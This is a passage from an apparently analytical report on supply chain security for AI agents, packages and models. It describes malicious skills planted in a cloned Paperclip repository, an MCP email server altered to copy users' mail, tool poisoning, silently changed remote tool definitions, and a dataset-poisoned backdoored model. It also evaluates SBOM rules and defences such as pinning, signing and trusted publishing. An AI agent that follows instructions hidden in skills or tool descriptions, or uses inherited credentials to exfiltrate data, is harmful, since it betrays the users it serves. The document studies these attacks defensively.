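An attacker can also publish a harmless copy of a popular skill and change it after people have installed it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such an attack on users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied Paperclip's public repository, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Three days later the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and one already had 2,264 installations. At that point their files still matched the originals.

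The attacker added malicious setup instructions to the skills on 11 July. That day, the registry listed the skills as trending, with about 46,600 installations across six of them. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. A reviewer on 5 July would have found the skills clean, and they gained some of the popularity that made them look trustworthy while they were still clean.

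The number of victims is unknown. The registry counted 1.7 million installations in total, but Zenity warns that these are not separate users. The skills shared a repository and referred to one another, and several had counts close to 300,000, so the same installations may have been counted once for each skill.

The links between the skills also helped hide the attack. The harmful instructions were in a setup guide that the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Skills for planning and for managing agents referred the agent to a general Paperclip skill, which referred it to the guide. A reviewer who read only the planning skill would have found nothing harmful, and an agent that never needed the guide could have had the skills installed for weeks without running the malware.

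The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Security researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The altered skills stayed up for 22 days. One attacker is a small sample, but the difference suggests that defenders watch PyPI much more closely than they watch skill registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August, reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills.

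### postmark-mcp

The first known malicious tool server also began as a copy. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had a public tool server that let agents send messages. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company published a copy of it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had never published its server there.

The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. The security company Koi discovered the change, and the developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Deleting the package did not remove it from users' computers, where it could keep copying their email.

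The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer of postmark-mcp uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. These dates do not fit Koi's presentation of the case as a warning that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Users had little time to come to trust the package, and many may have believed that it came from Postmark.

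The harm is uncertain too. Koi assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It calls this a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total across all versions. Neither source names a victim.

The postmark-mcp tool server ran on the user's own computer, and users installed it from npm like any other package. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line. Jia and colleagues found a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp in June 2026, and other skills in the same repository depended on it. The package is gone from npm, so such a reference would not deliver the malicious code by itself, but it shows how long a bad dependency can stay in written instructions.

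### Remote tools that change after approval

Pinning a version does not protect users of a tool server that runs on someone else's machine. The agent requests a list of tools from the server, which returns their names, descriptions and inputs. The Model Context Protocol specification allows this list to "change over time". Without changing the server's address, an operator could rewrite a description to include harmful instructions, or keep the description and change what the tool does with the data it receives.

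*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that the protocol cannot verify that a tool's definition is still the one a user approved, and that current clients do not alert users when it changes. The 28 July 2026 revision of the specification, summarised by Model Context Protocol (2026), bars servers from varying their tool lists between connections. This should make it harder for a compliant server to show a reviewer different tools from those other users get, but a malicious operator can ignore the rule.

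Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for changes in the official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version. About half of those changed their description, packages or address between versions, and 40.6% did so without changing any identifier. Most of these silent changes were to the description. More seriously, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves were malicious and expects most were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

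The 4,547 servers that changed are half of those with more than one version, but only 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, which followed the same registry over time, found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days and only 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers it observed for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

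These surveys cannot detect the most dangerous changes, such as the addition of a harmful tool, because the registry does not record tool definitions. *ProbeID* (2026) instead tested what tools do by running 18 servers at fixed versions and sending the same requests to 59 tools twice, a day apart. Four tools behaved differently the second time, but three of them belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. A server can therefore pass on new outside content even when its version is fixed, so a changed answer is weak evidence of an attack.

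Studies also differ on how often tool descriptions contain hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as tool poisoning. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns and found no examples. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which audited 414 servers on the public internet, lists 47 findings as tool poisoning. Kraishan's method would miss disguised instructions and any changes an operator made only on the live server, so its result is weak evidence that remote tools are safe from this attack. The two studies may also have defined tool poisoning differently.

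### Dependencies chosen while the agent works

A package manager works out a package's dependencies before the program runs, and a lockfile can then pin them. An agent works out a skill's dependencies later and in stages. It first reads only the names and descriptions of its skills, then loads the full instructions of a skill that seems relevant, and opens other files when the instructions call for them. Zhu and Wang point out that a skill's complete set of dependencies may therefore not exist when someone installs the skill, or even when the agent starts to use it.

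Zhu and Wang illustrate the danger with a hypothetical payment skill. A user allows the skill to pay one supplier using version 2.1 of a second skill. Before the payment, the second skill updates to version 2.2, which changes the recipient. The payment skill's files have not changed and its signature is still valid, but the user's permission now covers a payment the user never approved. In their sample of 549 real skills, 67 contained links that led outside the skill's folder, so a hash of the folder would not cover everything the agent might read.

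The agent also has some choice about which tools and skills it uses. If a tool is unavailable, it may try to get the same result with a command or a web browser, and the wording of a request can determine which skill it loads. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the skills that are installed, those the agent can see, and those it activates in a given run. A list of installed skills could include some that the agent didn't use on a given day and still omit a package that it fetched on its own.

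Packages normally run with the user's permissions too, but an agent also has accounts and can use them. Chen and colleagues explain that in many agent programs, an installed skill gets all the access of the program that runs it, without asking for each credential. Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions.

Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody reviewed. One inherited skill may read customer records and another may send messages, and an agent with both can send the records to an outsider. Jia and colleagues found 3,566 skills whose dependency graphs included signs of access to code repositories or issue trackers. In 2,600 of them, the signs came only from a dependency. These counts also rely on pattern matching, so some of the access may not be real.

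*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring a skill's intent and its authority separately. Counts of malicious skills omit benign skills with broad access, yet such a skill would be more useful to an attacker than a malicious one that can reach nothing of value. The paper cites a test by Nöther and others of 473 popular skills, most of which carried out a malicious action in at least one configuration. The test searched for the worst configuration, so it does not show how the skills behave with their default settings.

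## Bills of materials: what rules require and audits find

Few agent skills declare their dependencies, so Jia and colleagues had to reconstruct them. With a bill of materials, the producer would list them in advance. A bill of materials for software is called an SBOM, or an AI-BOM if it also covers models and datasets. Several governments recommend these lists, and the European Union will soon require SBOMs for many products. Their rules differ on how much of the dependency chain a list should cover.

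### What an SBOM records

The current US baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the agency published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, most of them from other countries. It lists nine fields about the SBOM itself, such as its author, date and the tool that generated it, and eight about each component.

The table fills in those eight fields for two components the invented furniture shop inherits. One is among the 13 packages its web library depends on, and the other is the chat model that someone fine-tuned to make the shop's own model.

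| Field | Inherited package | Inherited chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | date-helper | helpful-chat |
| Producer | Date Helper Project | Example Lab |
| Version | 2.4.1 | Unknown |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/date-helper@2.4.1 | example-lab/helpful-chat |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Unknown |
| Hash value | 7c1e… (shortened) | Unknown |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Relationship | The web library needs it | The shop's model is a fine-tuned copy of it |

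The package's identifier combines the registry, name and version in a standard pattern, so a program can match it with a security advisory. The chat model's entry is much less useful because the shop's model card names the chat model without a revision. The shop therefore doesn't know which version its own model came from. If attackers had replaced the chat model's files for a week, the shop could not tell from this entry whether its supplier had used the malicious ones. CISA asks authors to mark such gaps and to state whether they lack the information or are withholding it.

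### Generating the list and searching it

Developers usually generate an SBOM with a tool such as Syft or Microsoft's sbom-tool, which reads a project's dependency lists, lockfiles and build records. They can run the tool on the source code, during the build or on the finished program. The results may differ by stage, so CISA asks developers to record which one they used.

The stage at which a list is generated matters even more for agents. A list generated before the shop launched its agent would contain the 13 packages in the lockfile, but not the five that the agent installs while working. A list of what is on the server after the agent handles a refund could include all 18.

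When a company searches its stored bills of materials for a malicious release, it can use the recorded relationships to trace the package to the component that brought it in and to the finished product. For ordinary flaws, the company can also check for a VEX document, in which a producer states whether the flaw affects its product. Such a statement is less reassuring for a malicious package, because the package may have run during installation.

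### Fields for models and datasets

The two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were designed for software but now also cover AI. Both can record the origin, lineage and licence of a model or dataset, according to *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026).

SPDX groups its newer fields into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets, and has a relationship type that links a model to its training data. CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models, with a model card section for details such as the training method. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that checks SBOMs, would list each training dataset as a separate component. A program could then search for every model trained on a given dataset, which is harder if the dataset appears only in a written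 description.

Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX treats an agent skill as a separate component. Jia and colleagues therefore created SkillBOM, which gives each skill a unique identifier and can record its use of an outside service. SkillBOM is compatible with both formats, so companies could keep their existing search tools. The researchers also recommend that skill registries require a list of dependencies, separated into skills, packages and services, with a source and version for each.

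A bill of materials format provides fields, but somebody still has to supply the information. Friedman and Leiserson consider a model's lineage basic enough to include now, although merging and heavy retraining can make it hard to describe. They class a dataset's lineage as more difficult, because later users may not know the original sources or be able to check them. Many large commercial developers also treat their training data as a trade secret, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They recommend keeping the field and noting when the information is missing.

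### The G7 elements for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials in May. They add about 50 fields in seven groups, covering the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Producers should use them in addition to the general SBOM elements.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's definition of a dependency suits models better than CISA's. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs in order to operate. An adapter needs its base model, but a fine-tuned model runs without its parent, so the shop's chat model would not strictly count as depending on its parent. The G7 definition also includes components "largely derived" from others, which covers fine-tuned models and recombined datasets.

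The fields for model lineage are less precise. The parent model goes in a general description, along with the model's abilities and limitations, and has no separate field for its revision or hash. The guidance does not specify how many generations to record, so a producer could name only the immediate parent. Tool servers could appear under data flow, which includes connections to outside services. The working group considered but left out a field for how independently a system acts, which would help users judge the damage a compromised agent could do.

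Friedman and Leiserson object that the elements cannot serve as a minimum because the G7 agencies call them "not mandatory". This objection is fairly weak because CISA's elements do not create requirements either. Their complaint that some fields are too vague is stronger. One field is for a system's security controls, which could include anything from encryption to a locked server room. Two companies could fill it in honestly, and a customer might still be unable to compare their answers.

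### Federal purchasing in the United States

The director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget made US purchasing policy less strict in January 2026 with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). The withdrawn policy had required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software producers about how they developed their products, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

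Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware. They may, but need not, use contracts to require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. If they do so for a cloud platform, Vought tells them to ask for an SBOM of the environment in which the product runs. This could help with AI agents that install packages while they work. The policy does not set how many levels of dependencies an SBOM must cover, and it does not mention models or datasets.

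An agency can specify the depth by referring to CISA's elements, under which an SBOM should include every component, however far down the chain. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies because the tools available then could not reliably do more. The new version still lets producers leave out files that are not code. AI systems count as components, but a producer could argue that a dataset or a skill's written instructions are not code and omit them.

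### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, will make SBOMs compulsory from 11 December 2027 for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An SBOM must be machine-readable and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", as quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025).

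Some of the Act already applies. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists 11 September 2026 as the start of manufacturers' reporting obligations, which also cover older products. Once the SBOM requirement applies, a company that fails to meet it could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A list of top-level dependencies would reveal little about inherited components. Even if the furniture shop counted its model and skill as software, its list would have three entries and omit all 25 components the shop inherits. Only about a fifth of the Java packages in Google's first Log4j count used Log4j directly. If products followed the same pattern, top-level lists would have missed Log4j in about four out of five products that contained it.

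If every supplier shared its own short list, a reader could follow the lists from one product to the next and combine them into a full one. CISA accepts linked lists for this reason, as long as the recipient can open them all. The EU law does not guarantee such access. Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs, although authorities can request them, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a page on a site about EU cybersecurity rules. A customer may therefore have to wait for the manufacturer to search its own list.

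The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering models and datasets. Friedman and Leiserson note that it requires technical documentation of an AI system's software components, training methods and data sources, but does not require a bill of materials. A company could comply with a written report that is not machine-readable.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Inherited software | Models and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
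| CISA's minimum elements | Voluntary, July 2026 | All of it | No extra fields |
| US federal purchasing policy | January 2026, agencies may require an SBOM | No depth set | Not mentioned |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM compulsory from 11 December 2027 | Top level at least | Not named in the SBOM requirement |
| G7 elements for AI | Voluntary, May 2026 | As in general SBOM guidance | Fields for origin and lineage, no depth set |

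### How accurate the tools are on agent skills

CISA argues that SBOM tools have improved enough since 2021 that recipients can now expect accurate data. Jia and colleagues gave five widely used tools the much harder task of finding the dependencies of the 500 hand-labelled skills they also used to test their own program. The skills had 1,586 dependencies: 436 packages, 708 other skills and 442 outside services.

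They scored each tool with three common measures:

precision = correct dependencies reported / all dependencies reported

recall = correct dependencies reported / all real dependencies

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a tool lists things that are not dependencies, and recall falls when it misses real ones. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Microsoft's tool had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.15, so its F1 was 2 × 0.60 × 0.15 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.24.

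| Tool | Precision | Recall, all dependencies | F1, all dependencies | Recall, packages only | F1, packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanCode | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Syft | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Cdxgen | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ORT | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The overall scores make the tools look worse than they are, because their developers designed them to find packages, not skills or services. Only 27.5% of the dependencies were packages. A tool that found every package and made no mistakes would therefore have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.275 and an F1 of 0.43.

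The scores for packages alone are a fairer test but are still low. The tools normally read dependency lists and lockfiles, not prose. The results are good evidence that companies should not rely on these tools for skills, but they don't show much about how well the tools work on ordinary software.

The tools also produced lists of very different lengths for the same 500 skills. Their precision and recall imply that ORT reported about 330 packages and ScanCode about 740. The published scores do not show how many packages the lists had in common. For example, Syft and Cdxgen each found half of the real packages, but they may not have found the same ones.

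Missed packages matter most when a company searches its lists after an attack. Suppose it has 1,000 skills, and 100 of them need a package just found to be malicious. A tool with a recall of 0.56 would list the package for 56 of the 100 and miss it in the other 44. If the tool raised no false alarms, a clean result would cut the chance that a skill needs the package only from 10% to about 4.7% (44 of the 944 skills that appear safe). CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the component isn't on the list, but this company could not safely do so.

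Jia and colleagues' own program, designed for the task, did better, with an F1 of 0.95 overall and 0.93 for packages. They also tested a language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, which reached 0.52. The model found more of the dependencies than any of the five SBOM tools because it could recognise skills and services, but about half of what it reported was wrong. The comparison probably favours the researchers' program, since they designed both it and the test, and they tried only one language model with one set of instructions.

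### What model cards can supply

A tool that builds an AI-BOM from model cards can include only what publishers wrote in them. At the rates that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found on Hugging Face, a list of 1,000 typical models would lack a parent model for about 700 and a dataset for about 930. When the parent field is empty, the tool cannot distinguish a model trained from scratch from one whose publisher left out its origin.

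If a model card omits the model's immediate parent, an AI-BOM copied from the card could have every field filled in and still leave out the model an attacker had altered.

These rates describe model cards, and finished AI-BOMs could be much better. A company that trains its own model can identify the datasets and the parent model's exact revision from its training records. It can also hash the files before using them, although Friedman and Leiserson warn that this is difficult for very large datasets. The information is easiest to record during training, and a later user may have no way to recover it.

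### Whether lists speed up the response to an attack

Supporters of SBOMs mainly argue that they save time after a disclosure. CISA claims that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, but cites no measurement. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, likewise claims that AI-BOMs reduce response times but gives no figures.

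The claim is plausible even without them. If a company has 200 products and an engineer needs an hour to check each one for a malicious package, checking them all takes 200 hours. Searching 200 stored lists takes minutes. The saving would be smaller for a company that already keeps lockfiles for all its products in one place, because it could search those instead.

A simple comparison of companies with and without SBOMs would probably exaggerate the benefit, because companies that keep good SBOMs are also likely to have larger security teams, which would respond faster anyway. A more informative study would give similar teams the same products and the same advisory, provide SBOMs to only some of the teams, and measure how long each team takes and how many affected products it misses.

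Searching SBOMs quickly can help even after a malicious release has been taken down. Few companies could have searched theirs before PyPI quarantined the March 2026 LiteLLM releases, but a company that quickly found the affected systems afterwards would have known which credentials to revoke first. To do that, it would have needed an SBOM for the right build. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every build or release. A company that makes one each quarter could have installed and removed the malicious version without it appearing in any SBOM.

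### The criticism that a list prevents nothing

Critics are right that a bill of materials does not stop an attack. An accurate list of LiteLLM's packages would not have prevented the March attack, which came through the Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Under CISA's definition, Trivy was not a dependency, because LiteLLM did not need it to run. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and must be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

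A bill of materials can still lead to preventive work if someone acts on it. A company might notice that 40 of its products rely on one package with a single maintainer, then replace the package or help fund it. Friedman and Leiserson mention finding such concentrations of risk as one use for an inventory. But this work takes staff time, and a company that produces SBOMs only to satisfy a customer may never look at them.

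Cost is another objection. In a memo, Vought called the withdrawn US policy's accounting processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real security investment. The memo cites no measurements of cost or benefit, and CISA likewise cites none for its claim of faster response. The memo is also weak evidence against SBOMs in particular, because the withdrawn policy centred on producers' statements about their development practices, and the replacement policy still recommends SBOMs as an option.

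The effort of compiling bills of materials would be easier to justify if they began with useful information that is easy to collect. For packages, a tool can copy names, versions and hashes from a lockfile. For models, the exact revision and a hash of the weights are easy to record at download. Dataset lineage takes much more work to document, and a supplier may refuse to disclose it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments could first require producers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it, without prescribing a format. That would take less work than a full AI-BOM, but customers would have to trust the producer's answers. It would also be slow in an emergency, when thousands of customers might ask about the same component on the same day.

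Even a complete bill of materials can become outdated for an agent, because the agent's skills and tools can change after the producer has made the list. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AI-BOM can record what a system contains but not its state or behaviour at a given moment. A company that runs agents would also need a log of the skills, packages and servers that each agent used. After an attack, the company could search the log for systems that had used the malicious component, even if the component never appeared on any list.

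## Tests of defences on packages, models, datasets and agent tools

A bill of materials can help a company find an unsafe component, but it does not stop it from running. Other defences are meant to keep unsafe components out or limit the damage they do. Each provides a different assurance, and a malicious component can pass several of them.

| What the defence establishes | Defences | What it leaves open |
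|---|---|---|
| Unchanged bytes | Pinning with a hash, hashing a dataset | Whether the original was safe |
| Known origin | Signing, trusted publishing, provenance attestations | Whether the source was honest and in control of its own accounts |
| No recognised bad pattern | Scanners, dataset filters, backdoor detectors, waiting for others to report a problem | Anything nobody has looked for or noticed |
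| Limited damage | Formats without code, sandboxes, limited permissions | Harm within the limits |

### Pinning with hashes

When a developer pins a package with its hash, the installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops if the two differ. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by the company Mozilla.ai, demonstrates this with LiteLLM. A project pinned to version 1.82.6 would have rejected both malicious releases of March 2026. When checking hashes, Python's installer pip requires one for every inherited package too, so the check covers the whole dependency tree.

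A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer recorded, whether or not that file was safe.

Pinning works less well when developers pin only their direct dependencies, the packages they chose themselves. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) followed the dependency graphs of many packages and GitHub repositories over 12 months, using an npm feature that works out which versions would have been installed on a past date. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26% of the repositories, pinning the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates.

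This happens because npm can resolve conflicts by installing several versions of one package side by side. If a project pins an old version, another dependency may bring in a newer copy. The project then has both copies, and each can have unpinned dependencies of its own.

This result does not count against lockfiles, because they fix the inherited versions too. But He and colleagues point out that npm picks up new versions whenever someone regenerates the file. They also cite a survey of 17 experts and 134 developers in which pinning ranked among the three safeguards with the best ratio of usefulness to cost. The survey and the simulation are compatible if the respondents were thinking of pinning all dependencies, including inherited ones.

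Maintainers could achieve more by acting together. In a simulation of the whole npm network, pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen packages cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on their entire pinned dependency graph. However, a fix would have to wait for each of those maintainers to publish a new release, the same problem that slowed the Log4j repairs.

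Developers can pin a model's revision and hash in much the same way, but they cannot pin a remote tool server.

### Waiting before adopting a release

Many malicious releases stay available for only a few hours, so a project can avoid them by ignoring any release younger than a set number of days. Several package managers, including npm and uv, now have a setting for this. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has one too, but it delays only the updates the bot proposes. A developer who runs a fresh installation could still receive a release that is minutes old.

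The evidence for waiting comes from past attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. GitHub has made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot.

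Waiting three days before installing new releases would have stopped the chalk, axios and both LiteLLM attacks, but not event-stream, which went unnoticed for 78 days, or XZ Utils, which took 34 days to discover.

The blogger insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that these cases do not show what would happen if everyone waited. Some attacks are discovered only because somebody installs the release. For example, the March LiteLLM attack was exposed by a crash on an engineer's computer. If all users had waited a week, that discovery might have come a week later, just as they began to install the release. The objection is weaker for the chalk attack, which a security company's automated scans caught within about an hour. Scanners can check releases during the waiting period, so the benefit of a universal delay would depend on how many attacks they can find before anyone is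 harmed.

Few projects delayed Dependabot updates before GitHub changed the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) adopted a delay between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could establish one. The study did not measure whether the delay prevented any attacks.

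Waiting is costly when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Suppose a company adopts 20 urgent fixes a year, and each day without one carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in. A seven-day wait adds:

20 × 7 × 0.1% = 0.14 expected break-ins a year

If the same wait would prevent only 0.05 break-ins a year from malicious releases, it does more harm than good. Exempting 18 of the 20 fixes would cut the added risk to 0.014 and reverse the result. This invented example shows why GitHub applies its default only to updates that are not security fixes. The exemption helps only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a delay alone does not reveal whether a release is an urgent fix or an attack. Sonatype sells tools that compete with this approach, but it accepts a short delay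 as a fallback.

Waiting before installing also helps only if someone is checking for attacks in the meantime. The altered Paperclip skills stayed on a skill registry for 22 days, so neither a three-day nor a seven-day wait would have protected a user who installed them after the change. A wait of any length may do little against a poisoned model if nobody is testing the model for hidden behaviour.

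### Signing models

A signature lets users check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. OpenSSF's model signing project, which released version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025, applies this to models. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that issues a short-lived certificate for an account, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures they did not make. A user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the identity they expect.

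Model signing would help against an attacker who registers an abandoned Hugging Face account name. The attacker could publish a model under the old name but could not sign it as the original publisher. Users have to check the signature, however, and Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of such checks in the public code they studied.

A valid signature doesn't show what a model has learned. Suppose an attacker poisons the dataset of support conversations that the furniture shop's supplier uses for fine-tuning. The supplier trains the model honestly, saves it as safetensors and signs it. The shop correctly finds that every hash matches, the signature is genuine and the file contains no code, but the signed weights contain a backdoor. The supplier's honesty doesn't protect the shop, because the supplier doesn't know the backdoor is there.

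*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) proposes using Sigstore to sign models and to prove properties of the datasets behind them. A signed link between a model and its dataset would help users identify the models affected by a poisoned dataset without relying on model cards, but only after someone has discovered the poison by other means.

Signatures also fail when the attacker is the signer or controls the signing process, as with XZ Utils and the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026.

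### Trusted publishing and provenance

Trusted publishing removes the need for the kind of long-lived registry token that attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. In npm's version, described in *trusted publishers*, a maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

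An attacker cannot forge the identity token because GitHub signs it with a private key (Trail of Bits, *Trusted publishing*, 2023). For most public packages built from public repositories, npm also publishes a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced the package.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, which offers a competitor to LiteLLM, claims that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could publish a malicious package through a compromised developer account. Later attacks disproved the second claim. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, attackers used a Red Hat maintainer's account on 1 June 2026 to publish more than 30 malicious npm packages. They put a false release workflow on temporary branches of the repositories, and npm accepted the tokens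 it produced. The packages had valid provenance. GitHub's protection of the main branch didn't stop the attackers because they never touched that branch.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. LiteLLM's October release came from its genuine pipeline. In all these cases the provenance correctly identified where the package came from. Checking more than the attestation's validity could still have helped users. For example, provenance records can include the branch, and a rule that accepted only releases from the main branch might have rejected the Red Hat packages.

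npm now offers a further step called staged publishing. A workflow can upload a release, but a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer cannot approve it until npm has finished scanning it for malware. The workflow's own token cannot approve a release, so control of a GitHub repository is no longer enough. This is the kind of registry rule that LiteLLM lacked in October, when the attacker could switch off the project's own rules. It would have been weaker protection for axios, whose attackers controlled both the maintainer's computer and his npm account.

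Maintainers have to opt in to this stricter arrangement. The OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* describes npm's trusted publishing as "not ready for critical packages just yet". Staged approval partly addresses one of its concerns, that two-factor authentication is difficult to enforce.

### The npm trusted publishing flaw

In 2026 the security company Bloom Security found that npm could trust the wrong repository. GitHub gives every repository a permanent numeric ID and includes it in the identity token, but npm had recorded only the repository's name, which the owner can change. Golan Myers, who described the flaw in Bloom's disclosure, compared it to a lock that checks the address and not the owner of the house (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

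If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a package's repository, someone else might be able to register the old name and publish the package from there without stealing any credentials. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The malicious release would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the old name, a user who checked the attestation might see the name they expected.

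Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. The flaw affected only packages whose trusted repository had never published a release and whose old repository name was available. GitHub blocks reuse of the names of some widely copied repositories, and Myers told Zorz that Bloom had excluded those from the count. He did not know whether anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

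Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish a release. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID. An attacker therefore has much less time to claim a name. GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether it had also tied older configurations, which had already published releases, to permanent IDs.

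As with the abandoned account names on Hugging Face, the system used a name as a fixed identity, even though the name could pass to a new owner.

### Model formats that cannot run code

Safetensors avoids pickle, whereas PyTorch's restricted loading opens pickle files but permits only a short list of operations. Such a list can also block harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which another restricted loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models (20.2%). It rejected 36 of 51 YOLO image-detection models. Developers who meet errors this often may turn the protection off.

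A format that looks like plain data is not always safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats of five widely used machine learning libraries. Some store only weights, so the user must get the model's architecture from elsewhere. Others store the whole model, which is more convenient, but the file must then describe what the program should build. TensorFlow's SavedModel format, for example, stores its contents as data but can, by design, lead to arbitrary code execution.

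The researchers then examined tools that advertise safe loading of complete models and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run code. Some affected Keras, a library for building neural networks, even in its "safe mode" setting. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that such names made people trust the settings more. The flaws show that the program reading the file needs testing as well as the format, though they don't establish how often such programs fail.

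Pickle is still common despite the alternatives. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers of those 929 repositories included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

### Scanners for model files

A scanner reads a pickle file without loading it and looks for instructions that could be dangerous. Most scanners flag files based on the functions they import. This produces many false alarms, because harmless models sometimes need the same functions as malicious ones.

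Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners on a collection that included 706 harmless files. Each scanner's false-alarm rate covers only the harmless files it could read.

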